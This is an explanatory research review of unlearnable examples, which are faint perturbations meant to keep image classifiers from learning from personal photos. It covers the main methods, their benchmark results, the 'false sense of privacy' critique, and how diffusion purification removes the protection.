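# Unlearnable Examples and the False Sense of Data Privacy: Can Similar Data Undo the Protection?

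## How unlearnable examples are meant to protect personal data

An unlearnable example is a picture that its owner alters before publishing it, too slightly for a person to notice, with the aim that any machine-learning model trained on it will do badly on ordinary pictures. The idea took its present form in *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which reported that a kind of faint noise makes a picture useless for training a neural network and presented this as a way to make personal data "unexploitable". Security researchers call the technique an availability attack because it makes training data unavailable for learning, although the "attacker" is the person protecting their own pictures. Clearer terms are protector, for the person or tool that alters the pictures, and exploiter, for whoever trains on them without permission.

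The exploiter usually gets the pictures by scraping, which means using programs that copy material from websites in bulk. The standard worry is face recognition. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points to a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent. That company was Clearview AI, which the *New York Times* had exposed in 2020. Scraped pictures are also used to train image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "cat" or "truck". The law offers some remedies. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of technical protections for pictures, lists lawsuits by artists and by Getty Images against Stability AI, and the duty under the EU AI Act to publish summaries of training content. But lawsuits come after misuse, and the owner controls a picture only until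 its release. After that, the protector cannot strengthen the alteration, and the exploiter can do anything to the picture before training on it.

The literature describes two kinds of protector, the individual user and the platform. On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe preparing noise in advance from a public dataset, with one pattern per category, so that a user could add the "dog" pattern to a photograph of a dog. They planned an app for this. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) imagine a social media company that alters every picture before displaying it, which would protect both its users' privacy and its own competitive advantage in holding the data. Most experiments alter the entire training set, so they model the platform.

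### The objective

The protector wants two things at once: the picture must still look normal to its human audience, and a model trained on it must fail. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with one problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

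Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the protector's $n$ pictures and $y_i$ is its label, for instance "dog". The protective perturbation $\delta_i$ is the change the protector adds to that picture, colour value by colour value. $f_\theta$ is a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is. In the middle expression, the exploiter trains the classifier to find the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the protected pictures. In the first expression, the protector chooses, from all permitted perturbations, the ones that make this trained model do worst on clean pictures $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the original data. The last condition keeps each perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$ so that people don't notice it.

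The usual budget is 8/255. Each pixel in a digital picture has three colour values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, and this budget lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some methods instead limit the perturbation's overall size, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a 32 by 32 picture with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 allows a change of under 5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly, although single values may change more.

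Nobody can solve the nested problem directly for a deep network because, as Fowl and colleagues explain, a single improvement to the perturbations would require working backwards through the exploiter's whole training run. Every practical method therefore approximates the problem, and the methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it. They all assume, as Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) state in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, that the exploiter has the full set of protected pictures but neither the clean originals nor the perturbations.

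### How the main protections make their perturbations

Error-minimising noise (EMN) is Huang and colleagues' own method. It replaces the nested problem with an easier one in which both levels pull the same way:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

The protector trains a stand-in network for a few steps on the perturbed pictures, then adjusts the perturbations to lower the network's loss further, and repeats the cycle until the network classifies nearly everything correctly. A network learns by correcting its errors, so it should learn little from a picture that already produces almost no error. Huang and colleagues tested noise made separately for each picture and noise shared by a whole category. Shared noise is simpler to use but easier to undo. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) note in *Autoregressive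 Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that anyone can recover it by averaging the pictures of a category.

Robust error-minimising noise (REMN) is a repair. Adversarial training is a way of training in which the trainer shifts every picture slightly, at each step, in whatever direction raises the loss most. It restores the errors that EMN had suppressed. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that with shifts of up to 4/255 a network trained on EMN pictures reached 88.6% accuracy, against 89.5% for one trained the same way on clean pictures. They therefore inserted the worst-case shift into the objective, which becomes a minimisation over the network, a minimisation over the protective perturbation $\delta_i$ and a maximisation over the trainer's shift $s_i$:

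$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \Big[\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|s_i\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+s_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ has to exceed $r$, the largest shift the trainer makes, because otherwise the trainer can cancel the protection. Fu and colleagues also had to average over random crops and similar transformations while making the noise. Adversarial training at 4/255 brought accuracy back to about 90% without that step, but only to 48.2% with it. Making this noise takes more than 15 hours on a graphics processor for one small benchmark, according to Liu and colleagues.

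Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), from Fowl and colleagues, avoids the nesting by using a frozen network that has already been trained on clean data. The protector makes 250 small adjustments to each picture to push the network towards a wrong category, which is the same for every picture of a given class. All dogs might be pushed towards "cat", for example. Each picture keeps its true label. Researchers ordinarily use such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, to fool a finished model, but here the protector puts them into the training set.

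Linearly separable perturbations (LSP), from Yu and colleagues, require neither a neural network nor the pictures themselves. The method assigns each category its own corner of a high-dimensional cube and each picture a random point near its category's corner. It enlarges each coordinate of that point into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, lays the blocks side by side, crops the result to the size of the picture and reduces its intensity until it is faint. Perturbing a whole dataset takes less than three seconds on one processor core, compared with roughly an hour for EMN on a small benchmark. In tests without the enlargement, the random cropping and flipping that is routine in training defeated the protection.

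Autoregressive noise (AR), from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, also needs no network. It starts from random values along the top and left edges and fills in the rest through a 3 by 3 window that slides across the picture. In each position the method computes the ninth value from the eight before it,

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8},$$

with coefficients $\beta$ that belong to the picture's category and colour channel. It then discards the random edges and scales the pattern to an L2 budget of 1. The patterns look like complicated textures and differ from picture to picture, yet within a category they obey one rule. The authors used a single set of coefficients for three different datasets.

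Comparisons often include two other methods. Neural tangent attacks (NTGA) estimate how a very wide network would train, then optimise the perturbation against that estimate. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) puts its signal in a single pixel.

### Why a faint pattern spoils training

The accepted explanation for most of these methods is that they create a shortcut, a simple cue that goes with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Yu and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is gone. A protective perturbation works like the grass. The network quickly learns to use it to classify every training picture correctly, and so learns little about what a cow looks like. It then does poorly on clean test pictures, which lack the perturbation.

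Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries between categories, on the perturbations alone. It fitted those of EMN, NTGA and TAP with 100% accuracy and those of an untargeted variant of TAP with 91.5%, compared with 49.9% on the clean pictures. On its own, this result shows only that existing perturbations happen to be simple. Their LSP experiment is more telling because they built patterns with no property except being easy to separate, and these worked about as well as carefully optimised noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made a similar point for AR by setting the weights of a three-layer network by hand so that it sorted the patterns perfectly. Liu and colleagues generated perturbations with a purely linear model in under a minute, and these cut a network's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%.

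TAP fits the account less well. A network trained on TAP pictures often scores below chance, which a useless cue alone would not explain. Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbations carry real features of the wrong category, so a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" learns to associate cat features with the label "dog" and then labels clean cats as dogs. When they relabelled the perturbed pictures with the wrong categories that the perturbations had pushed the frozen network to predict, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.3% to 75.7%.

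A shortcut is tied to a label, which limits what it can protect. In this literature, "unlearnable" nearly always means unlearnable for classification. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained models for several tasks at once, including semantic segmentation (marking which object each pixel belongs to), and found that EMN, AR and OPS did little damage.

### The benchmarks and the undefended results

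Researchers test protections on a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 categories. SVHN consists of house-number digits photographed from the street. ImageNet-100 contains the first 100 categories of the much larger ImageNet collection, at 224 by 224 pixels. Of the four, its pictures are the most like those people post.

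The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of unseen clean pictures that the trained model classifies correctly. Low accuracy means the protection held. Blind guessing gives about 10% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on the other two, so those are the floors to compare with. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on each protected dataset with no attempt to remove the perturbations. Their averages over five runs, in per cent, were these:

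| Dataset | Clean | EMN | REMN | TAP | LSP | AR | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 66.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.1 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43.5 | not tested | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-10, every protection works against an exploiter who takes no countermeasures. On other datasets, some protections are weak even then. A digit classifier trained on TAP-protected images is still right two times in three. NTGA barely lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100, though Dolatabadi and colleagues had to run it there with a simpler stand-in network because they lacked the graphics memory. For LSP on ImageNet-100 they measured 43.5% accuracy, where Yu and colleagues had reported 11.0%. Training recipes explain part of such differences. EMN on CIFAR-10,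 for example, gives 24.9% in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, 19.9% in Fowl and colleagues' and 13.2% in Fu and colleagues'. A difference of five or ten points between papers therefore means little compared with a jump from 20% to 90% after a countermeasure.

### When only part of the data is protected

All those figures come from tests in which every training picture carried a perturbation, which a single user could never arrange. Huang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with only 80% of the pictures protected. A model trained on everything reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone. The protected pictures therefore added about two and a half points, far less than they would have added if clean, but the exploiter still ended up with a good classifier. Yu and colleagues saw the same with 90% of the data under EMN protection, where accuracy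 was 85.2% with the protected pictures and 82.6% without. Liu and colleagues treat this as a general limit, since protecting part of a dataset cannot lower overall accuracy by much. In this setting, the protector can hope at most that their own pictures add nothing to the exploiter's model.

The results differ when the protected part is a whole category. Huang and colleagues tested this with the class "bird", and Yu and colleagues with a randomly chosen class of CIFAR-10. When Yu and colleagues protected their class with EMN, the trained network recognised 2.4% of clean pictures from that class and 94.6% of those from the other nine. Face data is similar, because a face classifier treats each person as a category. Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in WebFace, a collection of more than 10,000 identities, and the trained network then identified those people correctly about 16% of the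 time, against 86% without protection. They made the noise using 100 identities from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs, so the protection also relied on similar data from elsewhere.

The one-category result applies to a real person only if the exploiter has no clean pictures of them. Fowl and colleagues concede that a scraper may have collected some before the protection came into use, or may find them elsewhere. Someone with ten years of unaltered photographs online is probably closer to the mixed case than to the bird example.

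An exploiter may also have a diffusion model trained on other people's pictures, and critics of unlearnable examples have emphasized this possibility most. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by adding random noise to a large collection of pictures in small steps and training a network to reverse the process. Once trained, it can turn pure noise, or a picture with noise added, into a clean picture similar to those it learned from.

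## The argument that the protection gives only an illusion of privacy

Several groups of researchers object that unlearnable examples mislead the people who rely on them. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that unexploitable data "might only be an illusion". Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, had already made a similar argument against tools that alter portraits. Together they make three claims. First, the exploiter acts after the protector and can choose a method to suit the protection. Second, similar unprotected pictures are always available to learn from. Third, people who trust the protection may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and end up worse off. The evidence for these claims is uneven,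 and a critic can accept one without the others. Despite its title, *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) makes a different argument. It defeats the protections by changing how the network trains, without using outside data.

### The exploiter moves second

In security research, a game is an exact list of who does what, in what order, and who wins. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues begin with the standard game for this kind of protection, which they call static. The protector takes labelled pictures $(X,Y)$ and publishes perturbed versions $X_{\text{adv}}$ with the same labels. The exploiter trains a model $f$ on them. The model then receives a new, unperturbed picture $x$ whose true label is $y$, and the protector wins if

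$$f(x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad O(X,X_{\text{adv}})=1,$$

where $O$ is an idealised judge that answers 1 when the perturbed pictures look close enough to the originals. The undefended benchmark results that Dolatabadi and colleagues report are outcomes of this game. It ends after one round, whereas real users keep posting and real scrapers keep collecting.

The dynamic game runs for rounds $i=1,2,3,\dots$ In each round the protector publishes new perturbed pictures $X^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}$, and the exploiter may train on any of the pictures published so far, $X^{(1)}_{\text{adv}}\cup\dots\cup X^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}$. Both sides may change their methods between rounds. Suppose that in round $i$ the exploiter finds a training method that works despite every perturbation used through some earlier round $j$. The exploiter can then train only on the pictures from rounds 1 to $j$, so it doesn't matter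 if the protector switched to much better perturbations in round $j+1$.

The strategy works for as long as the old pictures still resemble the new ones, which for faces is a long time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 could reliably recognise the same person at 30. They conclude that no arms race is possible. A protector who falls behind can improve only future pictures, because a scraper already holds the old ones. Each perturbation therefore has to defeat every method that anyone invents while the person still looks much the same.

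The exploiter can get such a method in two ways. One is to wait for better models, which doesn't require knowing that some pictures are perturbed. The other is to study the protection. A tool for the general public has to accept anyone's pictures, so the exploiter can run a public face collection through it and train a model on the original and perturbed versions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues report that both approaches worked against Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools for perturbing portraits. The protector has no similar advantage, because the exploiter's model is private and the protector never learns whether the perturbation worked. A tool that added a secret random element for each user might prevent the exploiter from learning to defeat it by studying it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the design of such a tool an open problem, and add that it would still fail against an exploiter who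 waits for better models.

This result comes from the order of moves, as a comparison with evasion shows. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a camera acts after the camera's operator has chosen a model and can adapt to that model, so in evasion the person hiding has the advantage.

This argument combines a fact, that a published picture cannot change, with a forecast, that a better method will come along. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues support the forecast with an experiment on ordinary photographs. They altered ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels per colour value to fool four classifiers that were current in 2015. Together, the four had the right answer among their top five guesses for 93% of the unaltered pictures and none of the altered ones. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 managed 36% and one from October 2020 managed 86%, against 97% on unaltered ones.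 Progress between those dates was uneven (two networks from 2019 scored 61%, well below the 79% of one from 2018), but the upward trend is clear enough. However, the experiment concerns pictures that fool a finished model. Shortcuts that spoil training might hold up differently over time, and only tests of the protections themselves can settle that.

The forecast also matters less for pictures that lose their value quickly. An exploiter who wants photographs of a product launched this year, or an artist's newest work, will not find them in old rounds. Two years of protection may be enough for the owners of such pictures. Faces are the worst case for the protector because they change slowly.

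Five years later, the point about order is generally accepted. Zhang and colleagues agree with it and observe that protection claims "most often collapse" against opponents who know about the protection. They classify about half of the 48 unlearnable-example methods in their table as non-adaptive.

### Pictures that nobody protected

Jiang and colleagues object that the protection is "merely effective if the unexploitable data is all that is accessible". The designers of the main protections do assume that an exploiter has only the protected pictures. But protectors can alter only their own pictures. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe a company that crawls social media to train a face recogniser. It may have no clean picture of a particular user, but it can have a large model of what faces look like in general. To deny the company that model, protectors would have to perturb practically every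 face on the web.

Similar data clearly exists for faces, pets and cars. The claim is weaker in fields where little data is public. Zhang and colleagues list protections for biomedical images, and unprotected scans of a rare condition may be few and hard to obtain. Jiang and colleagues require only "sufficient similarity" and give no threshold, so the strength of the claim depends on experiments that vary the outside data. An exploiter can also use outside data indirectly, by starting from the weights of a network that someone else has trained on it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that unlearnable examples remain vulnerable to exploiters who start from pretrained weights.

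Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make a harsher version of the argument under the heading "The game is already lost". They argue that "most users" already have unperturbed pictures of themselves online. An exploiter could collect only pictures posted before the first protection tools came out and match new photographs against those. Even a perfect perturbation would then come too late. They give no figure for "most users", and the argument does not apply to a child whose parents have posted no pictures, but it is hard to answer for an adult with a long-standing public profile. It also differs from Jiang and colleagues' argument, because an exploiter with old pictures of the same person does not need to remove any perturbation.

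### Whether the protection makes people careless

Third, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suppose that some privacy-conscious people upload their photographs only because they trust the protection. When it fails, these people have less privacy than if the tool had never existed, and the loss is permanent because nobody can recall a scraped picture.

The reasoning is sound for anyone who fits the description, but the authors ran no user study, and the number of such people is unknown. Fawkes had been downloaded half a million times by April 2021, which shows interest but not that anyone posted more. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, put the figure at nearly a million and note that few people regularly use such tools on the photographs they share, partly because the alterations visibly spoil the picture. They also cite research showing that the wish to look good often overrides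 privacy concerns. If so, the typical user would have posted anyway and has lost little by trying the tool. The people at risk are the cautious minority, whom the tool's promise might persuade to post.

That could change if the tools become more pleasant. Lagogiannis and colleagues built filters that protect a face while imitating popular Instagram styles, and participants in a 630-person study found them significantly more acceptable than earlier protections. The study did not measure whether people would post pictures they had been withholding.

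Defenders of these tools answer that a tool misleads only if it promises too much. Lagogiannis and colleagues say such obfuscation aims to "evade, obstruct, or buy time", with no promise of permanence, so a person who understands that aim is under no illusion. But the early publicity was bolder. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues quote Fawkes's offer of "strong protection", and the subtitle of *Unlearnable Examples* spoke of making personal data "unexploitable". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn of a risk unrelated to overconfidence. If an exploiter can detect perturbed pictures, the police might take an interest in whoever perturbed them.

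### What "privacy" means in this debate

Nearly every paper on unlearnable examples describes its result as privacy, though the experiments almost always measure test accuracy. Low test accuracy means that a model trained on the protected pictures generalises badly, which may not be what a person worried about privacy wants.

Someone who posts a picture may not want strangers to see it. Unlearnable examples do not prevent that and are not meant to, because the picture must look normal to its audience. An exploiter who removes the faint perturbation therefore sees hardly anything that an ordinary viewer could not, but does make the picture useful for training again. A perturbation designed to disrupt training also may not affect a model that is already trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can infer a person's location,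 activities and other sensitive attributes even when face recognition fails.

People who perturb their photos may want to stay unidentified, which is a separate matter from keeping a model from learning from those photos. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) explain why in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition. A modern system uses both training images and reference images. Training images, usually millions of them, teach a network to turn any face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists. Reference images are labelled pictures of the people the operator wants to recognise. The system stores their lists with the names attached and compares each unknown face with the stored lists. Many operators buy or license a ready-made network, and they can enrol a person from a single labelled photograph even if the network never trained on that person's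 pictures. Spoiling the training then achieves nothing, and the perturbation helps only if it also distorts the reference entry. The reference picture need not come from social media. Wenger and colleagues report that the FBI's database covers nearly 200 million US residents because the agency has access to driving-licence photographs.

A third possibility is that they want to keep secret that their record was in a dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the corresponding attack, which queries a model to decide whether it trained on a given record. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharges, where membership is itself sensitive. Poisoning experiments show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it keeps membership secret. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) reports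 that poisoned training data made the attack much more precise on a chosen category with little effect on the model's test performance. In *Truth Serum* (2022), the attackers inserted mislabelled copies of chosen CIFAR-100 pictures into the training data. For an attack that finds half of the true members, this cut the share of non-members wrongly identified as members from 2.5% to 0.025%. Neither poisoning paper tests unlearnable examples, and in both the poisoner wants to expose other people's records.

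Finally, a person may want the model to learn nothing from their picture. Test accuracy seems to measure exactly this, but Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found otherwise. The same research group had earlier proposed the AR protection. They trained a ResNet-18 on protected versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the network after every pass through the data. They then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean pictures. A network with random, untrained features reached 36.0% in this test, so anything well above that must come from features learned on the protected pictures. The best saved networks scored as follows:

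| Protection | Accuracy after retraining the last layer (%) | Difference from random features |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 70.0 | +34.0 |
| AR | 58.7 | +22.8 |
| NTGA | 57.1 | +21.2 |
| LSP | 43.3 | +7.3 |
| REMN | 41.0 | +5.1 |
| EMN, noise per picture | 39.6 | +3.6 |
| EMN, noise per category | 34.1 | −1.9 |

A network trained on TAP-protected pictures scores below chance on the test set but still learns a good deal that is useful, while one trained on EMN-protected pictures learns almost nothing useful. The experiment helps diagnose what a network has learned, but it would be a poor method for an exploiter because it requires clean, labelled pictures of the kind the protection is meant to withhold. Still, TAP fails owners who hoped that no model would learn from their pictures.

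### Whether the exploiter needs the protected pictures at all

The main objection to the critics draws on their own second claim. If the exploiter already has plenty of similar, unprotected pictures, it has little reason to use the protected ones. A company that wants to recognise dogs can train on pictures of other dogs, so its ability to clean up one family's dog photographs has little practical importance and is weak evidence of whether the protection worked. The mixed-data result from *Unlearnable Examples* supports this objection, since removing the noise perfectly could have added only about ten points of accuracy to what the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 gave by itself.

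Jiang and colleagues answer that the outside data may be small, unlabelled, different from the protected data and "alone not ideal for training a classifier". It needs only to show what clean pictures look like. In their default CIFAR-10 experiment, the exploiter has 10,000 unlabelled clean pictures and 50,000 labelled protected ones, so the protected set supplies all the labels and most of the pictures. In practice, labels for dogs and trucks are easy to get from existing models, and an exploiter who needs more pictures can scrape them or train on the unprotected pictures alongside the protected ones. For common categories, I think the objection largely succeeds.

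Pictures of other people can't replace the protected ones when an exploiter wants to identify named people. In their test on faces, Dolatabadi and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,572 identities in WebFace and gave the exploiter a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits from a separate collection. Such a model can supply information about what skin, eyes and lighting look like, but not about which face belongs to which name. Unless clean pictures of the same people turn up elsewhere, the exploiter can learn that link only from the protected pictures, once the perturbation is removed.

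An artist's style is a similar case, but it fits the critics' argument less well. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes protections against generators that imitate a particular artist. A distinctive style is, almost by definition, missing from other pictures, so an exploiter cannot replace the protected data. For the same reason, a model trained on other pictures may restore the protected ones badly, smoothing away the features that made them worth taking. The critics' argument is strongest where the protected pictures share their general structure with public data but differ in some detail that the exploiter wants. Faces fit that description well, since they all have much the same layout and the valuable detail is the identity. Common objects are so easy to replace that removing their protection matters little, and for very unusual material the removal may not work.

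The privacy interests also depend on how easily other data can replace the protected data. When it is easy to replace, its owner usually has a commercial stake, as when a platform wants to keep its collection to itself. Individuals have the most to lose over pictures that no other data can replace.

### Protection as a cost to the exploiter

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend the tools because they make scrapers' work harder. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the aim as a disincentive, since scrapers have less reason to take protected pictures if adding them to a training set makes the model no better. Wenger and colleagues say the tools they survey are meant to protect against operators who work at scale and have no interest in any one person, and that an operator who targets someone, for instance by hiring a private investigator, will probably succeed. On this view,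 the tools should be judged by how much extra work they cause, which Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to measure in additional data, computing time and queries.

The critics reply that the extra work is small. Dolatabadi and colleagues downloaded several of their diffusion models ready-made, and they clean a dataset once, after which any number of networks can train on it in the ordinary way. Jiang and colleagues report that their method takes about 70% less training time than methods based on adversarial training, the older countermeasure. That comparison makes the extra work look somewhat smaller than it is, because an exploiter deciding whether to use protected pictures would compare the work with ordinary training on unprotected ones, which needs no cleaning. An exploiter who waits for better models avoids the cleaning too.

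The protection also depends on how many people use it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that a company may not want to give up accuracy for robustness if only a small minority of users perturb their pictures, but they answer that it can keep its best model and use a robust one only when the first has low confidence. A scraper with billions of pictures can tolerate misidentifying a few thousand people. Those people may have real protection while they remain few, but wide adoption would give the scraper a reason to clean all its pictures, including those it collected from them years before.

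## How a diffusion model trained on other pictures removes the perturbation

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, to try to remove an unwanted perturbation along with it. The method began as a defence against adversarial examples. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used it to clean each picture just before a trained classifier processed it. An exploiter can purify a scraped training set in the same way before training on it. Dolatabadi and colleagues did this with a method called AVATAR, and Jiang and colleagues added steps that keep the cleaned picture closer to the input picture.

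### What the diffusion model learns

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which this work builds. They rescale a picture's colour values from the usual 0 to 255 so that they run from −1 to 1. Then they add Gaussian noise, which is a separate random amount for every value, drawn from a bell curve, and they do this 1,000 times. A fixed list of numbers $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_{1000}$, the noise schedule, sets how much noise each step adds. In the usual linear schedule, $\beta$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. One formula gives the result of the first $t$ steps at once:

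$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over the 1,000 steps, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades until almost only noise remains.

Training consists of drawing a clean picture, a step $t$ and some noise at random, combining them with this formula, and asking a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the result:

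$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\ \big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

A network can predict the noise well only if it has learned what pictures are like, for example that skies are smooth and edges continue. It needs no labels. Its prediction also gives the score, $s_\theta(x_t,t)=-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which is the direction in which a noisy picture would most quickly become more probable, judged by the training pictures. The exploiter's similar, unprotected data is used only to train this network, and the rest of the method is fixed arithmetic.

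### From protected picture to cleaned picture

AVATAR takes in the protected pictures with their labels, a finished diffusion model, and a noise level $t^*$, which is the step where the noising stops. The exploiter doesn't need the clean originals and doesn't need to know which protection the owner used. Writing the protected picture as the clean picture $x$ plus the perturbation $\delta$, the noising formula gives

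$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\delta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon .$$

The picture and the perturbation shrink by the same factor, and the noise covers both. The perturbation is far smaller than the picture, so a suitable $t^*$ can bury most of it while the picture's main features still show through. The diffusion model then works backwards from $t^*$ to 1, applying at each step

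$$\bar x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(\bar x_t+\beta_t\,s_\theta(\bar x_t,t)\Big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

Each step moves the picture slightly along the score, scales it back up to offset the earlier shrinking, and adds a small amount of fresh noise. Starting from $t^*$ rather than step 1,000 keeps the result close to the protected picture, because from pure noise the model would generate an unrelated one.

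The output is a new dataset with the same number of pictures and the same labels. On CIFAR-10, training on the cleaned pictures raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 8–25%, depending on the protection, to 85.7–91.6%. The diffusion model was trained on the original, unprotected versions of the same pictures. That favors the method, although Dolatabadi and colleagues found no loss when they trained the diffusion model on one subset of the dataset and protected another.

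Purification leaves a picture further from the original than the protected version was. Dolatabadi and colleagues purified clean CIFAR-10 pictures at $t^*=100$ and compared the results with the originals. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the average error in decibels (higher is better), was 22.5 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 19 brightness levels out of 255, more than twice the 8 levels that the perturbation may use. Purification still helps the exploiter because the new errors are not correlated with the label, so a network cannot use them as a shortcut.

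These errors lower the accuracy of models trained on the purified pictures. When Dolatabadi and colleagues purified unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.2%. Purified EMN, TAP and AR pictures gave 91.0%, 90.7% and 91.6%, so nearly all of the remaining gap to 94.5% comes from the cleaning rather than from leftover perturbation. Purified LSP pictures gave 85.7%, so some of that protection probably survived.

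### How much the noise does and how much the denoiser does

A numerical example, calculated for this report from Ho and colleagues' published settings, shows how the work is divided.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Rescaling them from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 doubles the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, or about 0.063. At $t^*=100$ on the linear schedule, $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.897, so the picture and the perturbation shrink to 0.947 of their size. This leaves a perturbation of at most 0.059 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.103}$, or about 0.32. On the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, the noise typically moves a value by about 41 levels and the perturbation moves it by at most 8, so nobody could find the perturbation by looking at one value.

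But the perturbation is a pattern across all 3,072 values, and small regular changes add up faster than random ones. Suppose that someone knew both the clean picture and the perturbation, and measured how strongly the noisy picture leans in the perturbation's direction. The strength of that signal, counted in standard deviations of the noise, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}}\ \le\ \frac{0.947\times0.0627\times\sqrt{3072}}{0.321}\ \approx\ 10.3 .$$

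A deviation of ten standard deviations almost never occurs by chance, so the perturbation would still be detectable with near certainty. For AR, whose L2 budget is 1, the corresponding figure is 5.9. Both figures are upper limits, because a network in training has access to neither the clean picture nor the pattern, and the 10.3 also assumes that every value uses its full budget. But the network trains on 5,000 pictures per category, many of them with related patterns, which makes a faint regularity easier to learn.

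Noise alone could bring the figure down to 1, but only at about step 500, when the picture would have 28% of its contrast left under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. An experiment in *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that light noise alone is often not enough. Training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures with light noise added and no denoising gave an accuracy of 20.4% for EMN, 27.1% for LSP and 33.1% for AR, at most moderately better than with no countermeasure. But accuracy for TAP was 84.9%, which suggests that its perturbations are unusually fragile.

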